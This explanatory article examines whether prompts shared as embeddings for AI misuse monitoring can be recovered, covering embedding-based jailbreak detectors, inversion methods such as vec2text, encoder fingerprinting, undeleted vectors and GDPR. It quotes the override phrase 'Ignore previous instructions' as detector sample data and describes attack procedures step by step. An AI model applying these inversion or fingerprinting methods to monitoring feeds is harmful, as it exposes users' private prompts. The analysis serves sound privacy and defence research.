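# Can prompts be recovered from shared text embeddings? The evidence and what it means for AI safety monitoring

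## Text embeddings and how safety monitoring uses them

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model is called an encoder, and engineers often call the list a vector. Search engines use embeddings to find a page about car repair for someone who typed "fixing my automobile", even though the two share no words. Companies that run AI models also use embeddings in safety monitoring, where they try to detect people using those models for fraud, hacking or other forbidden purposes.

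Monitoring involves comparing very large numbers of prompts, the messages that users type, which often contain private information such as names, illnesses and client files. To avoid sharing this information directly, a company could keep the text and send only the vectors to a sister service or a contractor. Whether this protects privacy depends on how much of a prompt the recipient can recover from its vector.

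### From a prompt to a vector

An encoder given the prompt "How do I pick a lock?" splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of arithmetic, which make each token's numbers depend on the tokens around it. A typical encoder then averages the lists into a single list, which has the same length for a six-word question as for a full page of text.

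Suppose that length were three, and the prompt came out as (2, 1, 2). Suppose also that "Ways to open a lock without its key" came out as (2, 2, 1), and "Recipe for lemon cake" as (1, 2, −2). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. For the two lock prompts, that gives 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Here both lengths are √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the lock and the cake, the top line is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×(−2) = 0, so the similarity is 0. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

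In a real vector, a person couldn't read any single number as standing for locks or cakes. Developers train the encoder on related texts until it places them close together, but they don't choose what each number represents.

Real vectors are also much longer, commonly 768 or 1,536 numbers, so they have room for far more than a topic label. Picking one topic out of a thousand takes about 10 bits. *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, a 2024 article in The Gradient by the computer scientist Jack Morris, gives the size of a vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each as 24,576 bits and compares this with a text of 32 tokens, or around 25 words. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so the whole text needs at most about 543 bits. The vector has roughly 45 times the space needed to store the text word for word, and a vector of 1,536 numbers has roughly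 90 times.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) looked for the upper limit on how much text a single vector can hold. They froze a language model and adjusted one input vector, separately for each text, until the model could reproduce that text from the vector. With Llama-3.1-8B, they rebuilt passages of 1,568 tokens at better than 99% accuracy. With random words, where the model could not guess what came next, they still reached 792 tokens. But they searched for the best possible vector for every text, whereas an ordinary encoder computes its vector in one pass and for a different purpose. Their result therefore shows how much a vector can hold, but doesn't estimate how much a monitoring system leaks.

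An encoder also discards information, since its layers can keep or lose information from the text but cannot add any. But Morris reports never seeing two different texts receive the same embedding in the experiments, so small differences in wording leave some trace in the embedding.

### What monitoring teams do with vectors

The simplest use is matching new prompts against ones that have already caused trouble. A team stores the vectors of the known prompts, and the system embeds each new prompt and raises an alarm if its vector lies close to a stored one. *Vigil*, an open-source scanner by the developer deadbits, works this way, though its documentation still describes it as experimental. In its sample output, the prompt "Ignore previous instructions" lies at a distance of 0.03 from the stored phrase "Ignore earlier instructions" and 0.07 from "Ignore preceding instructions", where zero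 means identical. A filter that searched for the exact wording of either stored phrase would miss this prompt. Matching works only if the same encoder produced all the vectors, so anyone who receives vectors for this purpose has to know which encoder made them.

NVIDIA researchers Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) write in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* that industry has increasingly adopted this kind of matching. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They gave each prompt the label of its nearest neighbour in a database of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The method missed 12% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the harmless prompts.

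That second figure matters for privacy. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, then out of 100,000 prompts such a system would flag about 88 real attacks and more than 3,100 innocent messages. If a company shared the vectors of everything it flagged, most would come from the prompts of people who had done nothing wrong.

A company could share the vectors it uses for matching among its own services, so that staff on each service can search their logs for the same attack. This is still a proposal. In *BinaryShield*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) design such an exchange for Microsoft-style services, using a coarser code in place of plain embeddings, which they consider unsafe to share. Companies could also share vectors with other developers. Vigil's developer already publishes sets of known attacks for others to load, with the text beside each embedding, so recovering text from those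 embeddings would reveal nothing new. Recovery would matter if a company released vectors from its own traffic but withheld the text.

Matching cannot find a kind of misuse that nobody has seen before, so teams also cluster their traffic. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Staff then look for groups that seem odd. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic caught a network of automated accounts this way, using a system that embeds summaries of conversations and keeps the processing in a restricted environment. The accounts were generating keywords for search-engine spam, but no single conversation broke the rules.

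An outside vendor can also do the clustering. The monitoring company Arize says in its *Embeddings FAQ* that customers can compute their own embeddings and send them in. Arize then charts the vectors and tracks how they move over time. The documented purpose is to detect drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives. The FAQ does not mention catching misuse, but customers could send embeddings to a vendor the same way for that purpose.

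The remaining use of embeddings is as input to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, a commercial-grade example, takes a vector of 768 numbers from a specified encoder instead of text and returns a yes or no with a probability. It uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect Overview* describes a download that contains both the encoder and the classifier, so a customer can run everything on one machine without sending vectors elsewhere. The design doesn't require this, and a customer could instead run the encoder locally and send the vectors to a classifier hosted by a vendor or another developer.

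These classifiers can beat plain matching, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Galinkin and Sablotny report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of attacks that set off an alarm (recall). On their own test set, the best classifier scored 0.83 and nearest-neighbour matching scored 0.79. The same classifier scored 0.96 on JailbreakHub, a collection of real jailbreaks, but that result may be inflated because they credit the same earlier work for JailbreakHub and for most of their training data. On ToxicChat, a set of conversations gathered for another purpose, the classifier missed 81% of the jailbreaks.

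Another research classifier, described in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024), reached a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.87 with embeddings from OpenAI. Anyone who used that design on live traffic would be sending the prompts themselves to OpenAI to get the embeddings, so whether OpenAI could recover the prompts from the embeddings would hardly matter.

### The assumption under test

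None of these documents describes a company that shares its users' prompt vectors with an outsider to catch misuse. The encoders, channels and classifiers exist, but joining them into such a feed is an inference. Before today's chatbots, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) proposed the broader idea in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, which was that providers of AI services should watch for signs of misuse by their customers. They listed feature vectors, a by-product of handling each request, among the data a provider could analyse.

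Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, went further and asked for monitoring in which the model's owner learns nothing specific about any user. They also describe two obstacles that apply closely to embeddings. In what they call the copy problem, whoever receives information can keep and reuse it. In the bundling problem, sharing one fact also discloses others that the sender doesn't want to share, as when a driver's licence shown to prove someone's age also reveals their height. A vector sent to show that a prompt resembles a known attack also contains whatever else the encoder kept from that prompt.

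Passing vectors on therefore rests on the assumption that they are safe to share without the text. This assumption is understandable. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that customers of hosted vector databases send the host only embeddings, never the text, and these embeddings look like random numbers to the engineer who sets this up.

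The assumption fails if a receiver can carry out inversion, attribute inference or membership inference. Inversion means reconstructing the text, exactly or nearly, from its embedding. Attribute inference means predicting a property of the text or its author, such as an illness or a native language, without recovering the words. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text or record is in a given set, for example whether a leaked memo is among the prompts from which a batch of vectors was computed.

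### How researchers score a reconstruction

Studies of inversion report how close the recovered text comes to the original, and the choice of score can change the picture completely. An invented case makes this plain. Suppose a user typed:

"How do I report theft from the charity by its treasurer, Helen Marsh?"

One attack on the vector produces "How do I report theft from the charity by its treasurer, Helen Walsh?" Another produces "Helen Marsh, charity treasurer, accused of stealing".

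Exact match is the share of texts that an attack reconstructs word for word. Neither of the two attempts is an exact match. The score needs a stated rule for capital letters, spacing and punctuation, because under a strict rule a single missing comma counts as a complete failure.

BLEU scores a reconstruction from 0 to 100 by how many of its short runs of words also occur in the original. It finds the share of matching runs of one, two, three and four words, multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root, then applies a penalty if the reconstruction is shorter than the original. Not counting punctuation, the "Walsh" version gets 12 of 13 single words right, 11 of 12 pairs, 10 of 11 triples and 9 of 10 runs of four. Those fractions multiply to 9/13, whose fourth root is 0.91, for a BLEU of 91. The other version shares no run of three words with the original, so its BLEU is 0 (some software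 smooths this to a small positive number).

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of reconstructed words that are in the original and the share of original words that the attack recovered. It ignores word order. Researchers usually multiply it by 100.

| Reconstruction | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 | Identifies the treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... its treasurer, Helen Walsh?" | no | 91 | 92 | no |
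| "Helen Marsh, charity treasurer, accused of stealing" | no | 0 | 40 | yes |

Helen Marsh would much prefer the reconstruction that scores 91.

BERTScore and cosine similarity can't be calculated by hand because both need a model. BERTScore uses a language model to compute a vector for each token in its context, pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. It gives credit when "stealing" replaces "theft", so it recognises paraphrases better than BLEU does. It probably also gives substantial credit when one surname replaces another.

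In inversion studies, cosine similarity compares the embedding of the original text with the embedding of the reconstructed text. An attacker can compute it without seeing the original text, so it can guide an attack, but it is a weak measure of harm. In Morris's account, a first attempt at inversion recovered the topic and some of the words, with a BLEU score of around 30, and already had a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

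Experiments also show that overall reconstruction scores can understate the harm from a leak. When Morris and colleagues attacked embeddings of short clinical notes containing made-up patient names, they reconstructed only 26% of the notes exactly but recovered 89% of the full names. Anyone judging a monitoring feed therefore needs a separate count of the recovered names, numbers and other details that would do harm if leaked.

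## Who receives the vectors and what they can do

A vector from a monitoring feed usually reaches more people than the team that asked for it. Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot flags a prompt and sends its vector to the team behind the company's coding assistant. That team can see the vector, and so can any vendor it hires to chart or classify its traffic. The firm that hosts the team's vector database also has a copy, as do the administrators who maintain the disks and backups, and anyone who steals a backup. If the team passes the vector to another AI developer, that developer's vendors, database host and administrators can get it too, as can anyone who steals its backups.

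How much each party can learn from the vectors depends on whether it knows which encoder made them, whether it can run its own texts through that encoder, and whether it has texts paired with their embeddings. It also depends on whether the party can tell that several vectors came from one user, and on what other information comes with the vectors.

| What a party has | Who is likely to have it | What it makes possible |
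|---|---|---|
| Vectors alone | A database host, or the thief of a backup | Grouping similar prompts and spotting repeated ones |
| The encoder's name | Any matching partner, or an outsider who works it out | Downloading the encoder, or paying for access to it |
| Free use of the encoder | Any receiver that matches its own prompts | Making unlimited text-embedding pairs, training an inverter, inverting without training, testing guesses |
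| Text-embedding pairs without the encoder | Someone who finds a leaked log containing both | Building a substitute encoder and inverting with its help |
| Many vectors under one user or session code | A receiver that looks for repeat offenders | Combining details from separate prompts |
| Metadata such as region or tools used | A receiver that needs context for its alarms | Narrowing down guesses and linking a vector to a person |

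An inverter is a model trained to reconstruct a text from its embedding. In a candidate test, someone embeds a guessed text and checks whether the result matches a shared vector.

A recipient's ability to recover text depends most on whether they can use the encoder freely. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares six published inversion methods, and five of them need this access. The sixth works without the encoder but needs a small set of leaked texts paired with their embeddings.

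User codes and metadata make a partial recovery more harmful. If one vector yields only the name of a small town and another only a rare illness, a shared session code could link them to a single patient. In the Microsoft design described earlier, Gill and colleagues send two further facts with each coded prompt: the tools the model used in its response and the geographical region. They class both as non-private and include them to help staff trace an attack to its source. The same metadata would presumably also help a curious receiver trace an innocent user whose prompt set off a false alarm. Gill and colleagues could not test this part of the design because no public dataset of such metadata exists.

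### Why matching hands over the encoder

Vectors can be matched only if they come from the same encoder, so the coding team in the example has to run its own logged prompts through the sender's encoder before it can search them for the attack.

Every receiver that does its own matching can therefore embed any text. Gill and colleagues specify that the other services use the "exact same technique" on their own prompts. In their design, this includes replacing names and account numbers with placeholders before embedding, so a receiver also knows how the sender prepared the text.

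With this access, a receiver could embed a million sentences from public websites to get a million text-embedding pairs, without any leak. Vec2text, the best-known inversion method, is trained on such pairs. Raelijohn and colleagues describe knowledge of the encoder and large sets of leaked pairs as strong assumptions about an attacker. They are strong assumptions for ordinary search systems, but a partner in a matching scheme has the encoder from the first day and can make the pairs.

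If the sender kept the encoder on its own servers, partners would have to send it their own users' prompts, which is the disclosure the scheme was meant to avoid. A query limit would not help much either, because a partner searching millions of logged prompts needs millions of queries and could easily hide a few hundred thousand extra ones among them.

Not every receiver does its own matching. A vendor like Arize can chart its customers' vectors without running the encoder. A company that hosts a classifier already has prompts paired with their vectors if it trained the classifier itself. The classifier works only on vectors from the encoder that produced its training data, so whoever trained it had both the labelled prompts and their vectors.

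### Finding out which encoder a system uses

Someone who steals a backup of the vectors may not know which encoder made them. The vectors' length can help identify it. Of the 13 encoders that Raelijohn and colleagues tested, only one produces vectors of 2,560 numbers, but six produce vectors of 768. If the thief also has the original text for one vector, they could identify the encoder by embedding that text with each likely encoder and seeing which one reproduces the vector.

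Without a known text, the thief could try the embedding inference attack, which Raelijohn and colleagues introduced in July 2026. It identifies the encoder inside a search system from the documents that the system returns. The attacker needs a copy of the document collection, which might be a public set of help pages, and a list of candidate encoders that includes the right one. The attack works without access to vectors, similarity scores or the order of the results.

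The attacker builds a private copy of the search system with each candidate encoder, sends the same query to the real system and to all the copies, and compares the results using the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of documents that appear in both sets of results, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose the real system returns documents 1, 2 and 3, while a copy using a candidate encoder returns documents 1, 2 and 7. They share two documents out of four, so J is 0.5. The right encoder would have returned the same three documents, giving a J of 1, so the attacker rules out this candidate. Different encoders sometimes return the same documents by chance, so a single J of 1 doesn't prove that a candidate is the right one. The attacker keeps sending queries until only one candidate is left.

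Raelijohn and colleagues tried this on about 7,400 passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection built from real Bing searches, treating each of the 13 encoders in turn as the unknown one. They had a language model write a question for each passage. When the system returned three documents per query, 1,249 of the 7,433 questions, or about one in six, could each distinguish all the encoders on its own. With five documents, 4,547 could, because longer lists are more likely to differ between encoders. An attacker choosing questions at random usually needed only a few.

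Unusual queries worked even better. The researchers wrote 11 strings of random letters, 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" and 11 questions about the system itself, and all 33 distinguished every encoder from the others. They repeated the test with three encoders on AnythingLLM, a free application in which a language model answers questions from a user's documents. The language model generally refused to answer the random strings, but the application still returned the documents it had found, which were all the attack needed.

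The main countermeasure is to return only documents whose similarity to the query exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.25 made almost no difference. At 0.50, all 33 strange queries stopped working and the number of useful questions fell from 1,249 to 580. At 0.75, only 8 useful questions were left. The effect on ordinary users depended on the encoder. With LaBSE, a threshold of 0.60 cut the share of relevant documents that a search found from 54% to 2%. With e5-large-v2, search quality did not suffer even at 0.75, but the filter still let through an average of 998.6 of every 1,000 documents, so it probably hid very little from an attacker. A company could also hide the documents from users or mix in random ones, but hiding them prevents users from checking an answer against its source, and adding random ones can make the answers worse.

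Raelijohn and colleagues tested only encoders that anyone can download, so the attack may work less well on commercial ones such as OpenAI's. They didn't test a monitoring system, but one that responded to each query with the closest entries from a public list of attacks would probably be vulnerable to the same procedure. A system that returned only an alarm would give an attacker much less to compare. The attack reveals only the encoder, so the attacker must still get the vectors from somewhere else.

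### Vectors that outlive their deletion

One source of vectors is a database whose owner believes they have been deleted. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each vector to its near neighbours so that a search can move from one to the next. Removing a vector would break those links, so to avoid repairing them, a database can mark the vector as deleted and leave it out of search results while keeping its numbers on the disk.

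Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, loaded 5,000 Wikipedia extracts into the ChromaDB database and deleted 500 of them with the normal command. Queries for the deleted records returned nothing, but the files on disk had not shrunk, and the researchers read all 500 deleted vectors back from the index, practically unchanged. In FAISS, a widely used search library, the type of index they tested has no delete function at all. Their evidence on a third product, Weaviate, is weaker because they could not read its storage format and saw only that the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

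They then ran vec2text on the recovered vectors and scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The Wikipedia extracts scored 0.207. In another test, vectors they had overwhelmed with random noise still scored 0.073, because the inverter writes fluent English that shares some common words with almost any text. That is a fairer baseline than the one they stress, encrypted vectors, which scored 0.000.

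The harm is clearer when the recovered text includes names. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted vectors of 98 biographies of living people. They also recovered 49.9% of the patients' surnames from the vectors of 1,000 invented clinical records, but none of the dates of birth or record numbers. The standard inverter recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, and its score rose substantially only after they retrained it on medical text and changed how it searched for words.

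They also conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know the encoder, but their experiment doesn't support this. They took texts recovered from one encoder's vectors and used three other encoders to measure how similar those texts were to the originals. They didn't invert any vectors from a different encoder in that test. When they tried the same inverter on OpenAI embeddings, the score was 0.020, lower than noise had scored on Wikipedia. This limits what a thief with an unidentified index file can do, but not what a matching partner can do, because the partner already knows the encoder.

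The researchers propose encrypting a user's vectors when that user asks for deletion, then destroying the key. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, and afterwards the researchers recovered nothing. The method works only if the key is unrecoverable, and an ordinary delete command in the database that holds the keys can leave the key readable on the disk, just as it left the vectors. The method also doesn't protect backups made before the encryption. A sender whose agreement includes a retention rule, such as deletion after 30 days, needs to ask what happens to the receiver's index files and backups as well as what its database returns.

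### When a vector counts as personal data

What a receiver can do with the vectors also affects its legal position. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the vectors meet that definition for the receiver, it has duties under the law to the people concerned.

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the Board could link to a name. Five complaints followed because the Board had not told people that Deloitte would receive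 their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU institutions, agreed with the complainants.

Comments with codes in place of names are pseudonymised data, which someone can link to a person only with additional information kept elsewhere. The Supervisor argued that such data are personal data for everyone who holds them, but the Court disagreed. The comments were still personal data for the Board, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify who wrote the comments by other means, such as cross-checking them against other information.

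The Court considers only means of identification that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. It disregards any means that the law prohibits or that would take a disproportionate effort. It did not decide whether Deloitte met the two conditions, because the complaint concerned the Board's duty to inform people. The Court held that this duty depends on whether the Board could identify people when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could do so later. The Official Journal of the EU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025) records that the Court sent the dispute back to the lower court to decide a remaining point.

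The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court noted that this regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR and that courts must interpret the two definitions alike. The legal scholar Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the ruling as supporting a relative approach, in which the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

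The European Commission tried to put this approach into the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a law that would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data, according to the lawyer Millendorf. The member states resisted, and a draft from February 2026 removed the new sentences, according to the privacy association IAPP, which described the draft after it leaked. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Unless the Council's negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission produce a different text, the existing definition applies, as the Court interpreted it.

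The ruling does not mention embeddings, so applying it to them is an inference. It applies most clearly to the company that sends the vectors. That company has the prompts and usually the users' accounts, so the vectors are personal data for it, just as the comments were for the Board. The company would have to tell users who will receive the vectors, or at least what kinds of recipients will, even if those recipients could never identify anyone.

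For a matching partner, the question is how much effort identification would take. A single pass of vec2text took Chakraborttii and colleagues 30.7 milliseconds per vector and came within 2% of the best score they reached with more passes. At that speed, one graphics processor could work through a million vectors in under nine hours, which would be hard to call a disproportionate effort.

Recovering a prompt doesn't always identify a person, though. "How do I pick a lock?" identifies nobody, even if a receiver recovers every word. The earlier question about Helen Marsh, the charity treasurer, identifies her even though somebody else typed it. A real feed would contain both kinds of prompt, and a partner could not separate them without inverting them first. A cautious sender would therefore treat the whole feed as personal data for any partner that can run the encoder. A vendor that only charts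 the vectors has a better argument that it is not handling personal data, as long as it has no realistic way to get the encoder and the vectors carry no user codes that it could look up elsewhere.

A contract that forbids inversion might strengthen the vendor's argument, but the Court referred to identification that the law prohibits and did not discuss whether a contractual ban has the same effect. The argument also covers only the vendor, because the Court held that data which are not personal for one holder can become personal when passed to someone with the means to identify people. If the vendor forwarded its vectors to a company that could run the encoder, they would probably count as personal data for that transfer and for everything the company did with them afterwards.

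## Recovering prompts with a trained inverter

A matching partner can make as many text-embedding pairs as it likes, and the most direct use for them is to train an inverter. The partner gives a model an embedding, compares its output with the original text, adjusts the model to bring the two closer, and repeats this for every pair. It can then run the inverter on a monitoring feed, where it has the vectors but not the text.

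### From loose words to whole sentences

The first inverters recovered a bag of words, meaning the words of a text without their order. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tested two designs on embeddings of sentences from books. The first made a separate yes-or-no prediction for every word in the vocabulary. With embeddings from BERT, a widely used language model, 90% of the words it returned were correct, but it found only 37% of the words in the sentences. The second predicted one word at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, and both figures were about 60%.

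The attack worked almost as well without samples of the victim's kind of text. When Song and Raghunathan trained the second design on 800,000 Wikipedia sentences instead of 200,000 sentences from books, its F1 score on text from books fell from 60 to 55.

A bag of words may not be enough to determine a sentence's meaning. "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" give the same bag, as Li, Xu and Song (2023) point out in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*. Their method, GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack), produces whole sentences using GPT-2, an early language model that predicts each word from the words before it. GEIA places the embedding before the first word, so every prediction depends on both the embedding and the preceding words.

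The results were fluent but inexact. One test sentence came from a chat in which somebody mentioned loving plants and hiking and being an environmental activist. GEIA produced "I love plants and have a love for hiking" from one encoder's vector and "You are a trees gal too!" from another's. For a question about the population of Fresno, it usually returned a similar question without the right city.

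Li and colleagues also ran a check that many later studies lack. They trained GPT-2 on the same chats without embeddings, giving it only the first word of each sentence. Its BLEU score was 0.15, or 2.8 when it was also given the preceding conversation. GEIA scored between 16 and 23, depending on the encoder, so most of what it recovered came from the embeddings rather than GPT-2's knowledge of how people chat.

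*Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) repeated Li and colleagues' work. GEIA's word scores were within about two points of the originals, but the older bag-of-words methods did better than Li and colleagues had reported. On sentences from Wikipedia, the better of the two older methods had a higher F1 score than GEIA with all five encoders. However, it recovered less than 3% of the names of people, places and other entities, while GEIA recovered 12% to 17%. In the chats, GEIA recovered 26% to 51% of them. Many of the words in a bag are words like "the" and "my", which are almost useless to an attacker.

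### How vec2text works

GEIA produces a sentence and stops, however far that sentence's own embedding lies from the target. In vec2text, Morris and colleagues added a step that anyone with the encoder can carry out, which is to embed the guess, measure how far it missed, and revise it. The aim is to find the text whose embedding is closest to the shared vector:

x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the shared vector, φ(x) is the embedding of a candidate text x, and argmax means the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. Nobody can try every candidate, because a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more than 10¹⁶³ texts of 32 tokens.

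Vec2text avoids most of that search with two trained models. Both start out as T5-base, a language model with about 220 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. The attack runs as follows:

1. The inverter turns the shared vector into a first guess. T5 expects a sequence of token vectors and not a single embedding, so a small added network first expands the embedding into 16 token-like vectors.
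2. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder to get its embedding.
3. The second model, called the corrector, takes four inputs: the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It outputs a revised text.
4. The attacker embeds the revised text and returns to step 3, for up to 50 rounds.

The difference in step 3 is the target's vector minus the guess's vector. If the target is the lock-picking prompt, with the vector (2, 1, 2), and the guess is "Ways to open a lock without its key", with the vector (2, 2, 1), the difference is (0, −1, 1). No rule translates those numbers into an edit, so the corrector has to learn from examples which changes of wording tend to go with which differences. To create these examples, Morris and colleagues ran the inverter over its own training passages and embedded its guesses. They then trained the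 corrector to output the true passages. The corrector is trained to make only one correction, but in practice it can keep correcting its own output.

A single line of revisions can get stuck, so the strongest version of the attack follows several at once. With a width of eight, the attacker keeps eight guesses, has the corrector propose eight revisions of each, then embeds all 64 and keeps the eight closest to the target. Over 50 rounds this takes up to 3,200 embeddings for one text, which a partner with its own copy of the encoder can easily compute.

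Morris and colleagues show the process on a sentence from a Wikipedia article about Nabo Gass, a German artist. The first guess already had the right name and country, and the later rounds fixed the rest:

| Round | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
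| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The last round added only a comma. The second round reached a similarity of 0.99 even though its text had the wrong birthday and town, so an attacker can't rely on the details of a close match. But two different texts almost never share an embedding, so an attacker who gets a similarity of exactly 1 can conclude that the text is right without seeing the original. Someone inverting a whole feed could use this to separate the prompts they had recovered exactly from those they had only approximated.

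An attacker who had a trained inverter but could not run the encoder would lose most of the exact recoveries. Morris and colleagues trained another version of the corrector that did not use the embeddings of its guesses, which require running the encoder. After 50 rounds without the wider search, it had recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal version. The first guess mattered much less. When they replaced it with random tokens, the attack still recovered 50.0% of texts after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when it started from the inverter's own guess.

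### The 2023 results and their reproduction

The best-known result in the field is that vec2text recovered 92% of texts exactly. The texts were Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, of the same kind as the five million passages used for training. The encoder was GTR-base, a free model for search. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated this test and others with the models that the vec2text team had released:

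| Encoder | Text length | Exact match in 2023 | Exact match in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 60.9% | 4.8% (different inverter) |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8.0% | 8.1% |

The drop from 60.9% to 4.8% occurred because Morris and colleagues released only one of their two inverters for ada-002, the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens rather than up to 32. Seputis and colleagues had to use it on short texts, where it worked badly. They also found that each released inverter did best on texts of the length it was trained for.

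The researchers did not train any models themselves, so their study confirms what the released models can do but doesn't test the training method. Some of their other scores were lower than the originals, such as a BLEU score of 8.6 instead of 22.8 on one set of biomedical passages. They suspect that the original team used different versions of the model and, for some datasets, samples as small as 90 texts.

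The exact-match rate was low at 81 tokens, but those reconstructions had a token F1 of 84, so they contained most of the words. Vec2text recovered very short texts exactly far more often, even from a source it wasn't trained on. It exactly recovered 66% of questions from the website Quora, which average about 16 tokens. Of the texts tested in 2023, these questions are probably the most similar to short chatbot prompts.

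In the clinical notes with invented names, the inverter's first guesses recovered only 11% of the full names, and the correction rounds raised this to 89%. Some of the misses were close, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson", and someone with a list of the hospital's patients and staff could often identify the right name from them.

Passwords are a harder test, because a language model can't work out a random string from its context. Seputis and colleagues took 1,000 passwords from each of three strength classes in a leaked collection and embedded each one by itself. They recovered 36% of the easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from ada-002 embeddings, and none from GTR embeddings. The results don't show whether a password can be recovered from the middle of a longer prompt, where the embedding must also encode the rest of the text.

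### A test on user instructions

Wikipedia passages and search results don't look much like what people type to a chatbot. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, ran a test closer to real prompts. They trained separate vec2text models for GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, using about 8.8 million web passages of up to 128 tokens from the MS MARCO collection.

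They then attacked the embeddings of texts between 60 and 80 characters long, 800 in each of five categories. The first category was general instructions from a public collection of a million user instructions. The second was health-related instructions from the same collection, picked out by keywords such as "symptom", "doctor" and "vaccine". For the third, a language model reworded the general instructions. The last two were Wikipedia passages and code snippets. The attack used at most five correction rounds and followed only one guess at a time.

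These are the shares of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing:

| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

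With OpenAI's encoder, the attack recovered about 196 of the 800 general instructions and about 379 (47.4%) of the 800 health-related ones. The health texts are questions and requests about health, not patient records, so the 47.4% rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would recover clinical notes. It is more relevant to a feed of chatbot prompts, because people ask chatbots such questions.

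Many of the failed recoveries were probably close to the original prompt. In one example from Elaasar and Lopes, the prompt was "What are the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?", and the attack on OpenAI's encoder produced a question about the symptoms and treatment of type 2 diabetes. They warn that some of their printed examples fall outside the length limit and may not come from the test set, so the examples show the kinds of error but not how common each kind is. They did not count how many names, numbers or other sensitive details the attack recovered.

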